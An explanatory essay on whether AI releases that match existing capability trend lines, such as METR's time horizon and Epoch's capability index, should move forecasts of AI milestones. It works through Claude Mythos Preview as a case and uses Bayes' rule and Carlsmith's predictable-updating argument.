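# Whether AI releases that match existing trend lines should move timeline estimates

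## Trend lines and the timeline estimates built on them

AI forecasters often plot the capabilities of past models against their release dates, fit a trend line and extend it into the future. They use the line to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as replacing software engineers or becoming "transformative", which usually means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many new models fall close to the extended line, and it is not obvious whether such releases should change the estimates.

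A good example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the system card, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. A newsletter analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that a faster trend might have begun, because Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's progress in two months. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

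In May, *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, countered that the model was only one to two months ahead of the trend line for all companies' models, with wide uncertainty, and less than a month ahead on hacking tests. GPT-5.5, already on general sale, did about as well at hacking. Mythos's lead was five to seven months against a line through Anthropic's models alone, and which line to use is disputed. Anthropic later offered a similar reassurance about Mythos 5, saying its abilities in AI research were "on the expected trendline of improvement".

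If a release does match the trend, one possible conclusion is that nobody should change their estimate, because the trend line already implied the result. Another is that it depends on the person, since someone who doubted the line or had never seen it learns something that a believer does not. An estimate might also move for reasons that have little to do with the line's slope, for instance because the model can do things the forecaster had expected only much further up the curve. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Mythos did not break the trend after allowing for its greater size and the time elapsed, although regaining the ability to build at that size was, in effect, a break. Mowshowitz still thought the model had crossed a threshold past which hacking ability becomes frightening.

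A timeline estimate spreads probability over many possible dates. For example, a forecaster might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 (the median), and a 20% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. The early end of this distribution depends mostly on how likely a sudden jump is, and the late end on how likely progress is to stop for decades. After a year of steady growth, the forecaster might cut the 10% to 7% because no jump occurred, and the 20% to 15% because progress didn't stop. The median could stay at 2034, so someone who followed only the median would miss both changes.

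Some published estimates give a median date, and others give the probability of arrival by a fixed date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports its contributors' probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which range from 35% to 65%. Contributors at the low end have a median of 2028 or later, and could move that median by years without changing their 35% estimate.

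### The time horizon

Two curves carry most of the argument. The better known comes from METR, a nonprofit research institute that tests AI models, and its unit is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) An AI model then attempts every task six times. It mostly completes the short ones and mostly fails the long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. In one common way of writing it,

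probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve stands at 0.8.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring,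 and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, treats the whole curve of success against task length as a fuller summary than the single point at 50%.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. In its first dataset, from March 2025, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line has steepened since. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), which used a revised set of 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the change came from swapping the tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with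 public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about ten.

METR's chart normally has a logarithmic vertical axis, so going from one hour to two takes up as much room as going from ten to twenty, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. In the January 2026 data, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) five hours and twenty minutes. Measured in minutes, the second increase is nearly five times as big as the first (260 against about 56). Measured in doublings, it is smaller (2.4 against 4.1), although it took nine months, compared with 23 for the first. Someone who thinks in hours of work will therefore find each new model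 more startling than the last, even if they all fall on a straight line on the logarithmic chart. I suspect a good deal of the disagreement over releases like Mythos comes from this difference in scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other, broader curve tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models' scores are relative to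 those two.

Epoch AI estimates the trend in its index by fitting a straight line to only the models that set a new record on release. The line through the thirteen such models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises 14 points a year. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the rate was 6 points a year. At the present rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to about 17 months of progress. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, includes some private benchmarks, and its scores can differ from Epoch's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores about 155 on Epoch's index and 152.5 on AECI.

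The ECI trend is straight without a logarithmic axis, but that may not mean capability is improving at a steady rate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so one more point need not mean the same improvement at 160 as at 130. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them directly.

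### From a line to a date

Getting from either curve to a date takes three numbers. The slope is how fast the measured capability rises, which for the time horizon means the doubling time. The level is how high the capability stands now. The required level is the height at which the forecaster thinks the milestone arrives. If the horizon is L today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is L × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to the required level and solving for t gives

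waiting time = doubling time × log2(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm simply counts the doublings still to go. (On the ECI, one divides the missing points by 14 to get years.)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could replace a company's programmers once its 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is 74 times a horizon of 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the growth would take a little over 22 months. Counting from late November 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about October 2028. The other rows change one input at a time.

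| Doubling time | Present level | Required level | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | 2,000 hours | 22 months |
| 7 months | 27 hours | 2,000 hours | 43 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 hours | 2,000 hours | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | 6,000 hours | 28 months |

The slope matters most here, because any error in it repeats with every doubling. It is also more reliably measured than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12 hours in the table is roughly 27 hours divided by that factor, and starting from 12 instead of 27 delays the forecast by only about four months.

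The error in the level could be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for real research work, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if Naam is right only about the level, the wait in the example grows by about 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon has been growing far more slowly than METR's trend implies, and slower growth would delay the date by much more.

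No test measures the required level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. A high benchmark score alone is little evidence that a model has reached that level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

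A release can affect any of the three inputs, or none. It adds one point to the fitted line, which barely changes the slope, though that point may matter to someone who expected the line to bend. It shows the present level to anyone who had not been keeping track. Experience with the model may also change a forecaster's mind about the required level. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports two of these effects together: Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

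An on-trend release does not change the date for a forecaster who already had all three numbers and keeps them. If the horizon doubles to 54 hours in 3.6 months, the remaining wait is 3.6 months shorter, but it is also counted from a date 3.6 months later.

Forecasters don't have exact numbers, so they put in ranges and get a distribution out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes doing this for the level at a fixed date, the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by then. Because recent doublings might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

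### Bayes' rule

How much a release should shift such a distribution depends on how well each hypothesis predicted it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

where P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and P(E) is the overall chance of seeing that evidence.

Say a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the present doubling time will hold and a 20% chance that growth has begun to stall. If the doubling time holds, the next major release has a 90% chance of landing on the trend line. If growth is stalling, the chance is 30%, since one model can still land above the new, slower trend. The overall chance of an on-trend release is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. If the release lands on the line, the probability that the doubling time holds rises to 0.72 ÷ 0.78, about 92%, and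 the probability of a stall falls to about 8%.

The whole shift comes from the ratio of 90 to 30. If a stalling trend had been just as likely as a continuing one to produce an on-trend model, the forecaster would have stayed at 80%, however impressive the model was.

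## What it means for a release to match a trend

A release is on trend if its score falls within the range predicted for that date by a trend line chosen before the release. Choosing the line beforehand matters most, because a commentator who picks it afterwards can usually find one that fits the model and another that doesn't. Anyone who claims a release is on trend has to settle the metric, the past models used to draw the line, and the width of the range in advance. They also need to say which version of the new model counts, and on what date.

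Epoch AI's forecast for the ECI is a good template. It includes a 90% prediction interval around the line through recent record-setting models, a range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. Epoch AI builds the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, because the scores are uncertain, and then allowing for the usual scatter of models around each line. On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the line is at 159.6 and the interval runs from 156.7 to 164.2. The line rises 14 points a year, so a model could be two and a half months behind it, or nearly four months ahead, and still count as on trend.

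Even this line is not strictly a test of Mythos, because Epoch AI fitted it in September and two of its thirteen models came out after Mythos. A line through only the eleven earlier record-setters, using their September scores, rises 13.4 points a year and reaches 158.8 on 7 April, about 0.7 points below Epoch's line. The difference is small here, but fitting a line after a surprising release tends to pull the line towards that release and make it look less surprising.

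### Where Mythos Preview landed

The table places Mythos Preview on four curves and converts its distance from each line into months of progress.

| Measure | Comparison line | Mythos Preview | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AECI | Anthropic's own models, up to Opus 4.6 | 5.8 points above | 5 months |
| ECI | Record-setting models from all companies | 1.5 to 2.2 points above (outside estimate) | 1 to 2 months |
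| Cyber-ECI | Trend in hacking scores since early 2025 | Well above | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| METR 50% time horizon | Doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) | About 0 months (4 behind to 7 ahead) |

The AECI figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos. Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its own models, ending with Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points equal 5.1 months. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same line, less than a month ahead, which Anthropic judged to be within the error bars of the historical trend.

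Epoch AI's table has no ECI score for Mythos Preview, and nobody measured one directly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 and calls it on trend. The estimate converts Anthropic's AECI data to Epoch AI's scale. Todd adds that it is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had apparently set the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, instead of the original, and the conversion didn't fully correct for this.

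For hacking, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend on this index, by three months (90% interval 1 to 5).

METR's result is the hardest to classify. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so a 131-day doubling time implies 16.6 hours on 7 April, almost exactly what METR measured. Before METR published, other people had inferred the horizon from other test scores and got very different results. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours, based on the relation between general test scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. Todd used the AECI and got about 40 hours. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of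 the release, one commenter used the model's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to infer a horizon 5.7 times as long as Opus 4.6's, or nearly 70 hours.

Donahue's forecast, fixed in advance, was correct, but it did not predict dates. Its success shows that the time horizon moved together with other scores, which would also have been true if they had all jumped.

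### Why the curves disagree

Mythos looks much further ahead on Anthropic's AECI than on Epoch AI's ECI, and the choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more programming and agentic work, while the ECI depends more on mathematics at the top end. Benchmark choice affects Claude models' scores in general. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the pattern in its title across most generations of Claude, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

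But the figure of 161 is converted from Anthropic's scores, so different benchmarks can't explain why the same scores give such different leads. Most of the gap comes from which models each line runs through. On Epoch AI's scale, Anthropic's best models had been well below the line for all companies: Opus 4.1 by 5.6 points, Opus 4.5 by 4.3 and Opus 4.6 by 2.2. A model could therefore rise nearly six points above Anthropic's own trend and pass the industry's by only one or two. *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam also read the data this way, and saw Claude move from substantially below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

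The same difference affects Opus 4.7 in the other direction. It is on trend by Anthropic's line, but its ECI of 155.9 is below 157.0, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for 16 April. The two results are compatible because Epoch AI's interval is for record-setting models, and Opus 4.7 didn't set a record.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks the correct comparison is within the Claude family. That makes sense for judging whether Anthropic has sped up. But a timeline estimate usually concerns when any company first reaches a milestone, so the trend through record-setting models from all companies is more useful. A company catching up with another can show a large acceleration on its own chart without bringing the milestone much closer.

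In May, *How good is Mythos?* put the model less than a month ahead of trend on hacking tests, but in June Epoch AI put it seven months ahead. Epoch AI traces much of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, meaning the best models already scored near the maximum. Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then revealed a gap that the older ones had hidden.

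Whether a release matches a trend also depends on which date is used. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version had been as good as the April one, dating the model from February would add 1.6 points to its lead over Anthropic's trend line, bringing the lead to six and a half months. The early version was weaker, at least at hacking, so the true correction is smaller. But companies differ in how long they hold models back, and on a chart of release dates, a delay looks like slower progress.

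Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores in the index as new results arrive. Its trend table gives Opus 4.7 a score of 155.9, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model's own page, gives 157. That page also puts Opus 4.6 about a point higher. Someone who compares a score from one version of the index with a trend line from the other could wrongly conclude that a model is a month ahead of the trend.

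### How little one point can show

METR's 95% interval for Mythos's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end is below Opus 4.6's 12 hours and would mean that Anthropic's models had got worse. At the upper end, the horizon would have doubled every four weeks since February. The measurement is compatible with a stall, the old trend or a sharp acceleration, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

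The interval is wide because Mythos is near the top of what the test can measure. A model that completes nearly every task leaves few failures for METR to use in positioning its curve. Todd notes that the longest task took 30 hours. The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, a statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks. METR estimated the times for the rest, and the statistician recalled hearing that only 60% of such estimates came within a factor of three of the real time.

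Anthropic has the same problem with the AECI. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are below Mythos's level, so few of them help to estimate its score precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to what Mythos does well.

Whether a release matches a trend also depends on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the method lower recent models' 50% horizons and often raise their 80% horizons. A forecaster comparing a new model with an old trend line therefore has to use the same method for both and say which success rate the line is for. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50% and on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

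Even a precise score for Mythos would hardly change the trend's slope. Adding its score of 161 to those of the eleven earlier record-setters on the ECI raises the slope from 13.4 to 14.0 points a year.

A model can also be on several trends at once. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the time horizon data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and a curve that levels off. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady growth, the horizon reaches one month of human work around September 2028 and 125 years around July 2032. One of the accelerating curves reaches those levels in November 2027 and December 2029, and the levelling curve almost never reaches either. The models in the data were on trend by all four curves, so a forecaster couldn't have used them to choose between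 the curves.

### Testing for a change of slope

One high score could be the start of a steeper trend line, or it could be a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. Scores from later models are needed to tell which, though Anthropic made an early attempt to do so for Mythos.

Anthropic split its trend at each of the three models before Mythos in turn. For each split, it fitted one line before the split and another after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the split at Opus 4.6, the second line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos. Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upward but said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

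Opus 4.7 was then back on the old trend line. This is only weak evidence for a single jump, because Opus 4.7 came out just nine days after Mythos and is a different kind of product. Anthropic's slope test also excludes it, because the test counts only models that beat the previous best.

Anthropic ran a check that other forecasters could copy. For each past release, it refitted the whole index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it is the newest. If so, a break at Mythos would mean little.

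The change of slope in 2024 has much better support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The reanalysis of METR's data reports a visible change in slope around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. These dates span six months, even though the data continued until at least November 2025. Detecting a change in slope requires data from many later models, and even then its date remains imprecise.

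In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more formal test, comparing eight candidate curves on each of four measures. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, checked the curve's predictions for the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Predictive accuracy is a better test than closeness of fit, since a flexible curve can match past data and still forecast badly. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

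The fourth measure, based on a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

### The objection to the vertical axis

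All of this assumes that the vertical axis measures something. Lewis doubts that any capability scale has equal units, and compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130. Similarly, if a classmate's chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two steps are equal in a standard statistical model, but the classmate may not have gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

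Steady progress on one scale can therefore be acceleration or a slowdown on another. Suppose four models are equally spaced on the ECI and score 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8% on some benchmark. The first two gains on that benchmark are 45 percentage points each, and the third is only 4.8. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

The objection weakens claims of acceleration more than claims that a release is on trend. Rescaling the axis doesn't change the order of the scores. 161 lies between 156.7 and 164.2, and it still does if all three numbers are squared or replaced by their logarithms. The date on which a given curve reaches 161 doesn't change either, so rescaling alters a lead measured in points but not one measured in months.

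The choice of scale matters earlier, when the forecaster fits a straight line. A line that is straight in ECI points will be curved on most other scales, and a new straight line fitted on one of those will predict different scores for next year. There may be no true scale, but forecasters can still compare how well straight lines on each scale have predicted later models' scores.

Lewis's second complaint is that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, a problem that a better choice of scale doesn't fix. Researchers tend to write tests that current models can partly pass, and companies then train on similar problems. The ECI and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024. Lewis suggests that both speedups may come from the same measurement artefact, although many people take them as two measures confirming each other. Even if a trend line predicted every release correctly,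 a forecaster might learn little from it about the ability they care about.

### A claim that could be false

A claim that a release will be on trend is worth testing only if it rules out results that could plausibly happen. Epoch AI's ECI forecast for autumn 2026 did this, using data from 1 September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no score. For example, a record-setting model released in mid-October had to score between about 163.5 and 172.8 to match the forecast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model took the record with 166, which is inside the range for any date from September to November. The forecast applied only to the general index. On Epoch AI's separate indices, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 on the latter.

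A score above 173 in mid-October would have shown that the trend line was too low. Showing that it was too high is harder, because the forecast covers only models that beat the previous record of 162.5. A disappointing model sets no record and is excluded, so a complete stall would never produce an off-trend release. Forecasters can detect a stall by also comparing the standing record with the forecast. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 17 September, the record would have been below Epoch AI's lower bound, and the trend would have failed even without a new release.

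## The argument that a predicted result carries no news

Suppose a forecaster adopts a trend line and the next major model lands on it. The case for leaving the timeline estimate alone goes like this:

1. The forecaster already expected the trend to continue.
2. The forecaster worked out the timeline estimate from that expectation.
3. The model landed where the trend line put it.
4. So the estimate should stay where it is.

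This argument is correct if "expected" means "certain". Someone who gave the result a 100% chance had ruled out every hypothesis under which it might not happen, so seeing it happen can't favour one of the remaining hypotheses over another. But hardly anyone is certain about the next model, and someone who was only 80% sure may still learn something from the result.

The argument's claim that the forecaster already expected the result is often the weakest, failing more than any other. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend" but that the public saw it as a massive flop. Many people had evidently expected more than the trend line implied. A few months later, coding agents that could finish whole projects surprised most people, including Wiblin, although the ECI had stayed on the faster trend it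 had followed since September 2024. Even people who extrapolate for a living can be surprised. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and within weeks the ones about software engineering felt much too conservative.

Some estimates also don't come from the trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes one that had given real weight to the possibility of unusually fast progress in 2025, so ordinary progress was a reason to think early arrival less likely.

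### Conservation of expected evidence

How far should a forecaster move after a result that was likely but not certain? The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the relevant rule its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Let H be the hypothesis that the milestone arrives by a certain date, and let E be an on-trend release. The release is either on trend or not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

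P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Each part equals the chance of that kind of release multiplied by the probability of H given that release:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

P(H given E) is the estimate the forecaster will hold after an on-trend release, and P(H given not E) is the estimate after an off-trend one. The right-hand side is therefore the average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, and it must equal the present estimate. Statisticians call the general version the law of total expectation.

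Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the next release will be on trend. The forecaster will put the chance of reaching the milestone by the chosen date at 45% if the release is on trend and at 20% if it falls short. The forecaster's present estimate must then be 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, which is 40%.

| Next release | Chance | Estimate afterwards | Change in points | Chance × change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
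| On trend | 80% | 45% | +5 | +4 |
| Below trend | 20% | 20% | −20 | −4 |

This forecaster is 80% confident that the estimate is about to rise to 45%, but should stay at 40% for now. If the forecaster moved to 45% early, the estimate could then only stay there or fall to 20%, so 45% would be too high. The current 40% is already the average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

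The rule also limits how far a likely result can raise an estimate. The estimate after an on-trend release can't exceed the present estimate divided by the probability of that release. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 40% chance and the release an 80% chance, the ceiling is 50%, and the estimate reaches it only if the milestone can't arrive in time without an on-trend release. The ceiling falls to 42.1% if the forecaster was 95% sure of the release, and to 40.4% at 99%. The no-news argument is therefore nearly right for forecasters who were almost certain of the release, at least about the bare fact that the model matched the trend.

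However, if the only alternative to an on-trend release was a disappointing one, a forecaster cannot consistently hold that the first means nothing and that the second would have meant a lot. A forecaster who would have lowered an estimate by 20 points after a miss has to raise it by some amount after a hit. The exception is a forecaster who also thought the model might beat the trend. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a result above the trend, which would have added 15 points, and a 10% chance of one below it, which would have subtracted 15. These cancel, so the on-trend release can leave the estimate unchanged.

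*Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023) gives a real example of roughly this kind, written in advance. Its author expected Google DeepMind's Gemini to be about as good as GPT-4, and would have been surprised by an average gap of more than ten percentage points across many benchmarks. A substantially better Gemini would have made the author slightly more confident in short timelines, and a substantially worse one would have moved the author slightly towards longer ones.

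Writing down every branch matters because a single branch can look reasonable by itself. Yudkowsky's essay opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. An evil life was taken as proof of the accused's guilt, and so was a good life, because witches were thought to try to appear virtuous. Anyone who attended only one trial would have heard only one of these arguments. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating an on-trend model as proof that AI is close, and a disappointing model as proof that companies are hiding their best work.

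### Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The same arithmetic applies to the probability that a milestone arrives by some date.

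Carlsmith observes that when a company releases a model like GPT-4, many people who weren't worried about AI see that it is better than the last one and become much more worried. This reaction makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, or if they also learned something else, such as that experts were signing letters of concern. But if people can already tell that GPT-5 will probably be impressive and that they'll be much more worried when they see it, they should be more worried now instead of waiting for its release.

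Carlsmith had made this mistake. Before GPT-4, Carlsmith knew about scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, and expected language models to keep improving quickly. Trying the new models was still a jolt. Carlsmith's explanation is that this knowledge had not shaped his gut expectations. If a new model suddenly feels real to someone, even though it contradicts nothing they would have predicted, the feeling is a sign that their earlier estimate left something out.

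For example, suppose someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise. The estimate in 2023 should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to imagine, so the person guesses 20% for the scary case and arrives at 18% overall. When the scary model appears, the estimate jumps to 50%. Someone who foresaw this jump could profit from it. At 20%, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe seems worth $20, so the person agrees in advance to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. When it does, the person thinks the ticket is worth $50 but still has to sell it for $30.

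Carlsmith's own numbers had a similar flaw. A 2021 report by Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. Dividing the second number by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. This implied that Carlsmith would be about 92% confident that things would be fine when facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled the 5% soon afterwards.

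#### How much higher an estimate can be expected to go

Carlsmith also says that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Both limits follow from the averaging rule. If a forecaster at 40% had a 60% chance of reaching 80%, those cases alone would contribute 48 points to the average, so the present estimate would have to be at least 48%.

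The limits are severe for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith takes the figure of 0.00002% for the probability of catastrophe from the philosopher David Thorstad. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance of it ever rising to 0.2%. Carlsmith then imagines that GPT-6 comes out and is, by the sceptic's own account, on trend, so the sceptic had given more than a 50% chance to a model at least this impressive. Seeing it can't double the sceptic's estimate, so the estimate must stay below 0.00004%. A sceptic who sees the model and starts to feel that 1% is about right must have had the wrong number before, or have learned something other than that progress continued.

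In that case Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number. Staying consistent with a careless estimate has no value, and few people who give a probability have derived it from a full set of future probabilities.

The limits also assume that a person's future judgment is worth trusting. Carlsmith's exception is someone with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash now just because they know it will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats one's future self as a kind of advisor. Someone who defers completely to an advisor should believe what they expect the advisor would believe after learning any evidence the advisor lacks and they have. A forecaster who gets carried away for a week after every launch shouldn't defer to the judgment they expect to have that week.

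#### When the direction is predictable

Carlsmith argues, contrary to a common view, that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them slightly more confident. In general, people should expect new evidence to support what they already think is likely. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time.

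The best exception is an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. You will most likely pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. You can predict this rise even though you'll probably survive.

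The forecaster in the table is in the same position. At 40%, the milestone will probably not arrive by the chosen date. But an on-trend release is likely, and it rules out one way the milestone could have failed to arrive, so the forecaster's next update will probably be upwards. That update should still be limited. A forecaster who jumps from 40% to 70% because a model matched the trend has overreacted, as has a boater who sees no sign and jumps from 8% to 50%.

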